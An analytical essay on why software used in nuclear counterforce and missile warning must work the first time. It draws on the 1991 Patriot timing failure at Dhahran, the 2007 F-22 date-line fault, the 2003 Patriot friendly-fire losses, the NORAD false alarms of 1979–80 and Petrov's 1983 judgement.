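# Time pressure and first-time reliability in automated nuclear counterforce operations

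## What counterforce is and how little time it allows

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons, the silos, trucks, submarines and aircraft that launch them, and the command systems that control them. Strategists contrast it with attacking cities. A disarming strike, which some writers call a "splendid first strike", is a counterforce attack that aims to leave the enemy unable to retaliate. Damage limitation is the more modest aim of destroying enemy weapons so that fewer land, without expecting to destroy them all.

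Damage limitation and a disarming strike require very different performance from the same weapons. Suppose an enemy has 200 warheads and an attack destroys 190 of them. The attack would be a major success at limiting damage, but it would fail as a disarming strike because the ten remaining warheads could still destroy ten cities.

A disarming strike must overcome the target's second-strike capability, which is its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The United States spreads its weapons across silo-based missiles, submarines and bombers. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, rates the submarines as the most survivable of the three. Much of the theory of nuclear peace depends on second-strike capability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) explains that a crisis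 is stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first. A state that trusts its ability to retaliate has little reason to feel that pressure.

Counterforce operations would also be short, lasting minutes or hours. In most wars, engineers can study a software failure after one engagement and send out a correction before the next. After an attack on nuclear forces, there may be no later engagement in which to use the correction.

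### Thirty minutes, less the paperwork

A long-range missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a missile from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. Procedure takes up most of this time. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the American procedure for responding to a Russian attack minute by minute. In this account, the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, advises the President, who alone can order a launch.

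| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | US infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot plumes |
| 4 | Warning crews report their confidence in the threat: no, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If the answer is medium or high, officers reach the President and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the President on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
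| 10–17 | The President deliberates |
| 17–20 | The President gives the order and proves his identity; the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate the order and ready their missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 50–60 | US missile warheads reach their targets |

The President gets about seven minutes. Other estimates differ a little. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put the figure below ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates twelve at most. All of these figures are outsiders' reconstructions of a procedure whose details the government keeps secret, so the exact number is less reliable than its rough size.

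The timetable also has no slack, because the last American missile leaves its silo in the same minute that the first Russian warhead can land. Any minute lost to a frozen screen or a dropped call shortens the President's deliberation or leads to the loss of missiles. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, both in exercises and in real events. The timetable does not work for an attack from a nearby submarine with a 15-minute flight time, since the American silos would not begin to fire until minute 22.

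This deadline is less binding for a defender than the table suggests. American submarines would probably survive an attack and bombers can take off early, so a President could wait for better information and retaliate later. A Carter-era critique published by the National Security Archive (2019) accepts that a President could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but argues that policy should not require him to. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) also stress that a President can always decline to fire and keep deliberating. They add that waiting can leave the country worse off and advise keeping the option of prompt use.

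An attacker who wants to destroy weapons on the ground must hit them before they are launched, because a warhead aimed at a silo cannot stop a missile that has already left it.

### Who sets the deadline

In a planned first strike, the attacker picks the date. It has years to build the weapons, test the software and rehearse, and it can postpone the strike if a test goes badly. After launch it has almost no time. Land-based missiles have no mechanism for disabling them in flight, as Hays points out, and the other side's satellites may detect the plumes within a minute. A defender as quick as the United States in Blair's timetable could launch all its silo-based missiles before a missile with a 30-minute flight time arrived. The attacker would therefore want to fire from close by, or to cripple the enemy's leadership and communications first, and these first attacks would have to work on the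 first try. Chambers and colleagues call an attack on national leaders the most worrying threat in terms of decision time.

A pre-emptive strike is different because the attacker acts in a crisis, believing that the enemy is about to fire, so time is short before launch as well as after it. Hays describes a crisis in which Russia disperses its mobile missiles while intruders disrupt NATO's networks and satellites pick up ambiguous heat signatures. A target list from last month would be partly wrong by then, and software that performed well in peacetime would be working on data unlike anything in its tests. Chambers and colleagues distinguish windows of hours or a few days from windows of minutes, and an opportunity to limit enemy nuclear forces before they are used could be either. A few days may be enough to correct a list of coordinates, but they seem much less likely to be enough to rewrite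 and retest the program that produced it.

Launch under attack means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land, as NTI's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016) describes it. Hays reserves the phrase for a launch after the first nuclear explosions and calls the earlier option launch on tactical warning. The flight time of the enemy's missiles sets the deadline, and the defender cannot choose when the attack comes. The warning system's software must work the first time, and the United States had several false warnings during the Cold War. Such a launch is retaliation, but it can also be counterforce if it targets the enemy's remaining weapons. Its effect is doubtful because American warheads would arrive 50 to 60 minutes after the Russian launch, when some of the targeted silos would be empty.

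### What software does in this chain

Nuclear operations have used computers since the 1950s. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe what software does now or could do. It combines satellite, radar and other sensor data into one picture and filters out false tracks. It calculates where and when each incoming missile will land. It could also search intelligence for new or moving targets, rank them, and propose which submarine or missile should take which target. After a strike, it could compare images and other signals to produce an estimate of what survived, which an attacker would need before deciding whether to fire again.

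Counterforce work is machine-assisted when software finds, ranks or recommends and a person decides. It is automated when software acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no person involved. A single chain can contain both. In the American system, as Saltini and colleagues describe it, software characterises threats, tracks the readiness of the forces and sets out options for leaders without waiting for a human request. It also composes the coded launch message, but only after a person has decided to launch.

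The label "machine-assisted" can hide large differences in how well a person can check the software's work. An officer with a week to examine a target list can reject half of it, but a President with seven minutes can choose among the options on the screen and has little chance of discovering that the software left one out or ranked them on bad data.

To guard against bad sensor data, the rule is that two different kinds of sensor must agree. Saltini and colleagues say that the American system triggers an alert only when two independent systems detect the threat. This seems to conflict with Blair's timetable, in which officers call the President several minutes before ground radars can detect anything. Hays is closer to Blair, allowing that infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the President. Most likely, the second sensor confirms an attack after the decision process has begun,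 in which case the check takes place during the few minutes the President has to decide.

### American practice in 2025 and 2026

Officials have said publicly that they want artificial intelligence (AI) in this system. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for every action critical to a President's decision on nuclear use. Congress had already adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. In August 2026 Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported that Admiral Richard Correll, who has since taken over the command, had listed AI integration among current modernization efforts. He also expects adversaries to use AI, and warned in a speech that month that it could speed up an enemy's targeting and leave less time for decisions,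 according to a summary in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.

It is much less clear how far the work has gone. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated, with machines detecting and tracking possible launches and human operators interpreting the results. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would find connections across satellite, radar and intelligence data.

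Saltini and colleagues go further and think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. They cite, among other evidence, OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the laboratories and agencies responsible for American nuclear weapons. But they describe those projects as research and model evaluation, which are some distance from warning or targeting. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (June 2026) likewise argues from contracts and officers' statements that AI is entering nuclear operations, but it too identifies no confirmed programme that selects nuclear targets. By contrast, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from work such as cybersecurity for command systems. The department is focusing on conventional uses, including intelligence analysis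 and planning for operations in Iran. Horowitz calls the evidence on nuclear integration "nascent", at best. That seems right, and because of secrecy the evidence may remain limited even if the practice changes.

### What a repair would involve

An operational fix is any repair people make while a system is in use, such as a software patch, a restart, a manual workaround, a change of tactics or a second attempt.

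To patch a fault, somebody has to notice it, diagnose it, write the repair, test it, and distribute it to every machine that needs it. Noticing can be the slowest step. If a targeting program has placed a group of silos a kilometre from their true position, nothing looks wrong until the warheads land, half an hour after launch. This would be a shared fault, one error that makes many weapons fail together because they use the same software or data. Launching a large salvo doesn't protect against such a fault.

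Testing is slow because an untested patch to nuclear software could easily be worse than the fault it is meant to fix. The United States formally certifies important parts of its nuclear command system, a process Hays describes as ensuring that a system will perform exactly as intended, even under attack. The certification rules are secret, and outsiders do not know how long the process takes or whether an emergency version exists.

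Distribution also has physical limits. Submerged missile submarines listen to very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater. Saltini and colleagues describe the fixed transmitters as sending one-way messages, so a crew cannot use that channel to report a fault. The channel also seems unsuited to delivering new software, since a launch order, by Blair's account, is about half the length of a tweet.

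Simpler fixes skip some of these steps. A restart needs no diagnosis, and a second attempt needs only a spare weapon and the knowledge that the first one missed. But if the first salvo lands at minute 30 and the attacker instantly learns which silos survived, a second salvo with the same flight time lands at minute 60 or later. By then, a defender that can launch in 22 minutes has had ample time to use whatever survived. Second attempts are more plausible against a defender that is slow or has decided to ride out the attack.

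### Three things people call confidence

If nobody can repair a system during an operation, the attacker has to rely on the confidence it had in the system beforehand. "Confidence" has at least three meanings in this subject.

The first meaning is reliability, the probability that a system does its job when called on, whether or not anyone knows that probability. The second is statistical confidence, which is how strongly test results support a claim about reliability. A missile design that has worked in all three of its test flights has a perfect record, but a design with a true reliability of only 70% would produce the same record about one time in three. The third is the decision-maker's belief, which may follow the evidence or may depend more on a persuasive briefing.

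The warning crews' report at minute four expresses a belief about one event. A crew can sincerely report high confidence based on a sensor with a hidden fault. Machine learning makes the terms more confusing, because such programs often attach a confidence score to their own output. Horowitz points out that a program for detecting nuclear attack would have to learn from simulated data, because there is no large record of real attacks. A score of 99% from such a program describes how well the input fits what it learned from simulations, and the program could still be badly wrong about real events.

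Horowitz expects people to overrate a technology early on and fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for its errors. As the technology matures, they may underrate it and ignore warnings they should heed. He also argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike capability are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. This argument depends on what a government believes about its forces, so a government that wrongly thinks an enemy could find its submarines would feel the same pull towards faster, more automated systems as one whose submarines really could be found.

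## The Patriot failure at Dhahran, 1991

The Patriot is a mobile American air-defence system that fires interceptors at aircraft and missiles. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used it against Iraq's Scud short-range ballistic missiles. On the evening of 25 February, a Scud with a conventional warhead hit a warehouse near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where American soldiers were living. It killed 28 of them and wounded about 100. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base, did not fire at the Scud.

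Army engineers learned of a fault in the Patriot's software two weeks before the attack. They had corrected it by the day of the attack, but the correction did not reach Dhahran until the day after. Few military software failures have such a complete public record, which includes the arithmetic of the error and the dates of most steps in the repair.

### How a clock error moved the radar's search area

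A Patriot radar tracks a missile through a series of detections. After each one, the computer predicts where the missile should be next and sets a "range gate", a limited region of sky around that point. The system processes only what appears inside the gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time since the last detection, so an error in time becomes an error in position. A Scud travels about 1.7 kilometres per second, so an error of a tenth of a second would put the gate about 170 metres out of place.

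The US General Accounting Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the computer kept time. An internal clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started, and the software converted that count into seconds. This meant multiplying by 0.1, a number that has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer was a 1970s design that handled only 24 binary digits at a time, so it cut the number short. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the shortened value was too small by one part in 1,048,576. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, and the error was

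3,600,000 × 0.1 s ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.343 s.

The error grew in proportion to running time, as GAO's figures show:

| Hours since the last restart | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials told GAO that a Patriot would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its length, which took about 20 hours. That implies a gate roughly 275 metres long. Alpha Battery had been running for about 100 hours, so its radar was searching about two and a half gate lengths from where the Scud would have been. (The distances in the table assume a Scud somewhat faster than the speed GAO gives elsewhere. At the slower speed the final shift would be about 575 metres, still far outside the gate.)

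Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both readings are wrong by a third of a second, the errors cancel when the computer subtracts one from the other. He inquired further and learned that programmers had modified the software for the Gulf to handle fast ballistic missiles. One change added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. About half a dozen places in the program needed the routine, and the programmers missed some of them. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the whole accumulated error remained in the result.

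GAO doesn't mention the incomplete change, and Skeel doesn't name his informants. But unlike GAO, Skeel explains why the error failed to cancel. If he is right, a hurried improvement made a harmless rounding error dangerous.

### Why short tests never showed it

The Patriot's designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, which flew at less than half the speed of a Scud. They expected a battery to run for a few hours in one place and then move to avoid detection. After an hour of running, the range gate was off by seven metres, and the radar could still track a Scud after eight hours. To see the failure, a test team would have had to leave the computer on for most of a day before giving it a target.

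More short tests would not have helped, because even in a thousand one-hour tests the clock never passes one hour. *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that crews in missile-defence tests usually know to within several hours when to expect a target, whereas crews in the Gulf waited for days. The Patriot had intercepted all six of its targets on the test range before the war, but those successes were not evidence of how a battery would perform after a hundred hours of continuous operation.

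The Army also had little time to test the Patriot against ballistic missiles. Joe DeAntona, who commanded a different battery at Dhahran, told Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Scud Buster* (2021) that his unit was due to begin those tests in New Mexico in August or September 1990. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August, and the battery left for Saudi Arabia nine days later with the Army's only two interceptors of the newest type. After the war the Army ran an endurance test to look for other faults that long running might cause.

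### Fifteen days from data to delivery

GAO's dates cover most steps of the operational fix, although they give no separate time for testing.

| Date in 1991 | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the gate after eight hours | Noticing |
| 11–16 February | Engineers confirm the loss of accuracy and write a correction | Diagnosis and repair |
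| 16 February | The Army releases the corrected software | Distribution begins |
| 21 February | The project office warns users about "very long run times" | Warning |
| 25 February | The Scud hits the barracks | |
| 26 February | The corrected software reaches Dhahran | Distribution ends |

The Army might have noticed the fault sooner if American commanders had recorded data from their Patriots. The system had no built-in data recorder, and the commanders left their portable recorders unused because they feared that the devices might shut it down. Israeli commanders used theirs, which is how the project office got its data. American recordings could have exposed the fault only after the incomplete change that Skeel describes.

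Diagnosis and repair took five days, and the engineers probably could not have saved much of that time without checking their work less carefully. Distribution took ten days, which Army officials told GAO went on arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Each battery also had to shut down for one or two hours to install the new software. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), a report on Army documents released to the Associated Press, dates the tape's arrival in Saudi Arabia to 24 February, the day before the attack. This is consistent with the tape reaching the battery on 26 February if it took two days to get there from its point of arrival. In that case, faster delivery inside Saudi Arabia would have been enough to get the software there before the attack.

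The warning was the easiest step to shorten. On 11 February the project office had data showing that the gate shifted by 20% in eight hours. Since the shift grew steadily, it would reach 50%, the point at which the system could no longer track its target, after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials never used the data to work out this limit. If they had, they could have told every crew on 12 February to restart its computer each morning and evening.

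### The restart nobody ordered

A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Crews usually switched their computers off briefly after several hours, but nobody had told them that skipping this could make the radar miss Scuds. The engineers assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for the fault to matter, and they treated it as minor. The Seattle Times reported that the Army sent no alert at all. GAO investigated for longer and interviewed the project office, so it is probably right that a message went out on 21 February, but the message did not define "very long", so a crew could hardly have acted on it.

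Alpha Battery's last continuous run must have begun by the afternoon of 21 February, the day of that message. By GAO's figures, the battery lost the ability to track a Scud around midday on 22 February, and it stayed on duty in that condition for more than three days. The Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* lists two Scuds fired at Dhahran on 23 February. One flew wide and the other broke up, so neither seems to have given the crew reason to suspect a problem.

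Crews also had some reason to keep their systems on. On 16 February a Scud had fallen into the harbour at Al Jubayl, about 500 feet from stored ammunition, while the local Patriot battery was down for maintenance. On 25 February, the only other battery within range of the incoming Scud was out of operation. A crew would still have accepted 90 seconds offline if it had known about the fault, but otherwise it had no reason to.

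One officer saw the failure as it happened. According to the Seattle Times, Major Larry Hollars, the battalion commander, was watching a monitor in an underground bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base. He could see that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. A Scud covers 20 miles in about 20 seconds, so even if he had known the cause and had the computer restarted at once, it would still have been restarting when the warhead landed.

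The corrected software might not have saved the soldiers. Army investigators called the software fault the most likely explanation but said that nobody would ever know the cause for certain. Even with a working radar, a Patriot interceptor could have missed. The Federation of American Scientists article cites an analysis of video footage in which Patriots missed at least 28 of 29 Scuds, although the Army at first claimed to have shot down nearly all of them.

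### The fighters that could turn back

On 10 February 2007, a group of US Air Force F-22s left Hawaii for Okinawa on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. FlightGlobal reported twelve aircraft, while some other accounts say six. On the way, they lost navigation, fuel data and part of their communications. Government Executive's *Raptor’s Roost* (2007) attributed the failure to software that malfunctioned at the International Date Line, though the Air Force would not confirm this. The pilots could not restart the systems and followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii in clear weather.

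According to Time, one pilot contacted the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, during the flight, and the company produced a patch within 48 hours. The Air Force waited several more days before trying again. *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) quotes the responsible general as saying that the jets would not leave "until we are confident there are no further issues". The jets landed in Okinawa on 17 and 18 February, according to the Air Force's own account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007).

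The aircraft shared this fault, so sending more would only have added aircraft without navigation. But the pilots knew within moments that something was wrong, and they had somewhere to go. Alpha Battery's crew could have fixed their problem with a restart, but they had no sign that they needed one. The retired general Don Shepperd told CNN that the same failure in combat would have put the pilots "in real trouble", according to a transcript printed in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*.

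### Trusting the screen in 2003

The Army had improved the Patriot by the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but it then failed in a different way, by targeting friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar. In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

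A task force of the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and had probably stopped every one. It gave three explanations for the losses of friendly aircraft, but warned that the evidence was often too thin to establish exact causes. First, the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Second, batteries received little information from other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone". Third, the operating procedure was "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software.

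The board thought this last arrangement would suit a heavy missile attack, but the war in Iraq involved nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft in 30 days. As a hypothetical example, if the software had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, and an operator who believed every alarm would have been wrong about four times out of five. If the same software had faced a thousand missiles and a few dozen aircraft, its alarms would almost always have been right.

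Several things about the Patriot encouraged automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked. MIT Technology Review describes a control station that displays the computer's conclusions as icons. When the software classified a friendly jet as a missile, the operator saw the symbol for a missile. Checking the classification would have required another source of information, and the board found that crews had few. Crews also had very little time. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile. According to the same slides, holding fire against a real missile could kill thousands, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. With those stakes, an operator could think carefully and still decide to trust the machine.

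The physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times that, with Iraq's air force grounded, there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*). An operator could have known this without the computer, but a rule against firing at aeroplanes would have been hard to apply when the software had labelled the aeroplane a missile.

"Bias" may also put too much of the blame on individual operators. The Army had trained them to trust the system, though it knew of at least one weakness. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said too small a share of aircraft had been positively identified in exercises. The briefing recommended running the batteries manually. The board also wanted more operator control, and said this would require new software, displays and training.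 But more control takes time, and in a heavy attack a crew that stopped to question every icon would let missiles through.

Dhahran shows a form of automation bias that is harder to correct than the one in 2003, when a sceptical operator could at least have questioned the symbol on the screen. Alpha Battery's crew saw no target, and the screen is also empty nearly all the time when the system is working.

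### The same repair against a half-hour flight

The Army took 15 days after receiving the Israeli data to deliver corrected software to Dhahran. Lockheed Martin wrote its F-22 patch in two days, with the aircraft safely on the ground and no enemy interfering. Even that two-day repair took 96 times as long as a long-range missile's half-hour flight.

The corrected Patriot software probably arrived too late to help in the Gulf War, at least in eastern Saudi Arabia. The Department of Defense's list for that region ends with a Scud that flew over Dhahran towards Qatar at 1:26 a.m. on 26 February, the day the software arrived. The Army could still apply the lessons of the failure in later conflicts, but a nuclear attacker whose disarming strike failed might face retaliation within the hour, and knowing what had gone wrong with its software would be of little use.

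A fault exactly like Alpha Battery's would be less likely to go unnoticed in a nuclear warning system. These systems run day and night in peacetime, so errors that build up with running time have years to appear. Peacetime running is much less likely to reveal faults that depend on conditions during an attack, such as a flood of real missile tracks or the sudden loss of several sensors. Software that plans or directs a first strike would run under real conditions only once, and the missiles, unlike the F-22s, could not turn back.

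A restart is the only repair in these cases quick enough for a nuclear timetable. A ninety-second restart would use about a fifth of the seven minutes a President has to deliberate in Blair's reconstruction. The delay could be worthwhile if the crew had rehearsed the restart and knew that it cured the fault. They would also have to realise that the system had failed. At Dhahran, the battalion commander realised this with about 20 seconds left.

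## The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, American warning officers saw Soviet missiles on their screens that did not exist. This was the opposite of the failure at Dhahran, where the crew's screen was empty while a real missile approached. Nobody could repair the computers during the alerts. The officers ended each alert by comparing the screens with other information and concluding that the screens were wrong.

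The warnings came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Its computers combined data from infrared satellites and ground radars and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the 1980 alerts for the Armed Services Committee, explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to those command posts. An officer at SAC could therefore see both NORAD's processed picture and some of the data behind it.

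False signals were routine. Officers held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Only four events in those 18 months led to a "threat assessment conference", which included senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The highest-level conference, which would have included the President, had never taken place.

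### A test on the live screens

In November 1979, engineers at Cheyenne Mountain were testing new attack-warning software against a simulated world war, according to the U.S. Space Force. Messages from the simulation got into the live warning system, which automatically passed them to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. In a memo to President Carter included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 ballistic missiles.

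The size of this attack looked plausible. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the pattern as that of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. The officers doubted the warning because of the sensor data. According to Brown, people at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and detected nothing.

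Brown says officers conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to give its assessment. The accounts may differ because Brown counts from the first alarm and the Foundation counts from when the data appeared.

In those few minutes, ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, though the President was not aboard (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown's version is probably more reliable, because he wrote within two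 weeks of the event and ran the department that would have given the orders, although he was trying to reassure the President.

The best-known story about that night is less reliable. Robert Gates, who later became Defense Secretary, wrote in his memoirs that an aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 2,200 missiles. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the President when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and published it in 1996, and its number of missiles matches neither of the figures above.

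Investigators never fully explained how the simulation reached the live displays. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) attributes the error to a person wrongly connecting a computer that was running a test tape. But four months after the incident, NORAD's commander wrote that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The National Security Archive reports that NORAD could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money.

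Brown assured Carter that the problem could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. The permanent fix was a test centre outside the mountain, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). It began operating on 29 September 1980, more than ten months after the false alarm.

### Twos in place of zeros

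At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, whose screens showed nothing. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. Borning puts the number of B-52s involved at about 100. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed submarine-launched missiles.

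The President's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days later. Another airborne command post, in the Pacific, took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons the officers doubted the displays. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change in any order that a real attack would follow, and they differed between command posts.

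Borning says the alert was cancelled after three minutes and 12 seconds, which is probably how long the officers took to decide that the data were false. But *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, says that false numbers came and went at various command posts for about 20 minutes, and that SAC did not end its alert until about half an hour after the first false number appeared. A real salvo of land-based missiles would have landed by then. Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" after the officers had made their decision, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of stray data.

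On 5 June the cause was "as yet undetermined", according to Brzezinski's fact sheet. NORAD had left its computers running in the same configuration, hoping the error would recur. It did at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) calls the new data "almost identical" to the old. This time officers resolved the warning without a threat assessment conference, and NORAD then switched to its backup computer. The fault had also caused a smaller error on 28 May, so it produced three false warnings in ten days before anyone identified it.

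NORAD waited for the intermittent fault to recur on the live warning system. This is a reasonable way to find such a fault, but it meant that bomber crews prepared for nuclear war because of a problem NORAD already knew it had.

Investigators traced the error to a 46-cent chip in a communications computer. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the attack-warning format, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos, so "000" could become "002" or "200". The computers that analysed the sensor data were working properly. NORAD's officers had no display of the messages they were sending to other command posts, and Borning notes that the system used none of the standard methods for detecting errors in messages. Such a method would have reduced the chip's failure to a maintenance problem.

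| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 May 1980 | A small version of the error appears |
| 3 June | First full alert |
| 5 June | Cause unknown; command posts keep a secure telephone line open as a stopgap |
| 6 June | The error recurs; NORAD switches to its backup computer |
| 12 June | The Joint Chiefs forbid commanders to raise alert levels on computer-generated data unless sensors directly confirm it |
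| Mid-June | Pentagon officials publicly blame the chip |
| 12 July | Brown tells Carter that NORAD cannot make the chip fail again in tests |
| By 9 October | NORAD has a new format for line checks, error detection, and a display of outgoing messages |
| June 1981 | Planned date for automatic switching to a second computer |

The quickest changes were the telephone line and the new rule about confirmation, but neither fixed the faulty equipment. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Under the new instructions, he would usually compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting them. The technical repairs took months, and GAO told Congress in 1985 that NORAD was still reporting false events.

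Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, and Borning agreed. GAO, however, wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgements can be right, because no one was preparing to fire, but Soviet leaders had already complained in secret about the 1979 alarm and might have seen a hundred bombers starting their engines in June 1980.

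### Petrov's five missiles

The Soviet warning system also failed, on 26 September 1983 (UPI, 2019). Satellites signalled one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellites' sensors.

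Petrov recalled in interviews years later that he had thought the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also said that the satellite system was new, that he did not fully trust it, and that he had a gut feeling. Ground radars did not pick up any missiles either, although he had to make his report before they could have settled the question.

He had these doubts less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were very bad. The false alarm stayed secret for years. When Borning researched his 1987 article, he could not find out whether there had been any Soviet false alarms.

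Petrov reasoned that five missiles were too few for a real attack. That reasoning would not have worked in Colorado in 1979, because the false warning there showed an attack as large as a real one. If the satellites had reported 500 missiles to Petrov instead of five, he would have had to rely on the radars and his distrust of a new warning system.

### When a second sensor helps

The sensors were right in November 1979 and June 1980. The errors arose between the sensors and the display screens, and officers caught them because some of the sensor data reached them by another route. In 1983 the satellites were wrong, so the correction had to come from a different kind of sensor or from human judgement.

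The American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree works because something that causes a false alarm in an infrared satellite is unlikely to cause one in a radar. Sunlight reflected off clouds can trigger the satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Borning recounts that in October 1960 a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon, and the warning system reported a massive missile attack with 99.9% certainty. The moon would not have triggered an infrared satellite, which looks for burning rocket motors.

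The value of the second sensor depends on its errors being independent of the first sensor's. Suppose each kind of sensor gives a false warning in one hour out of every 1,000. If the errors are unrelated, both sensors will be wrong in the same hour about once in 114 years. Now suppose both depend on the same program, and a fault in it makes both report an attack in one hour out of every 10,000. They will then give a false warning together about once every 14 months, even though each sensor is nearly as reliable as before.

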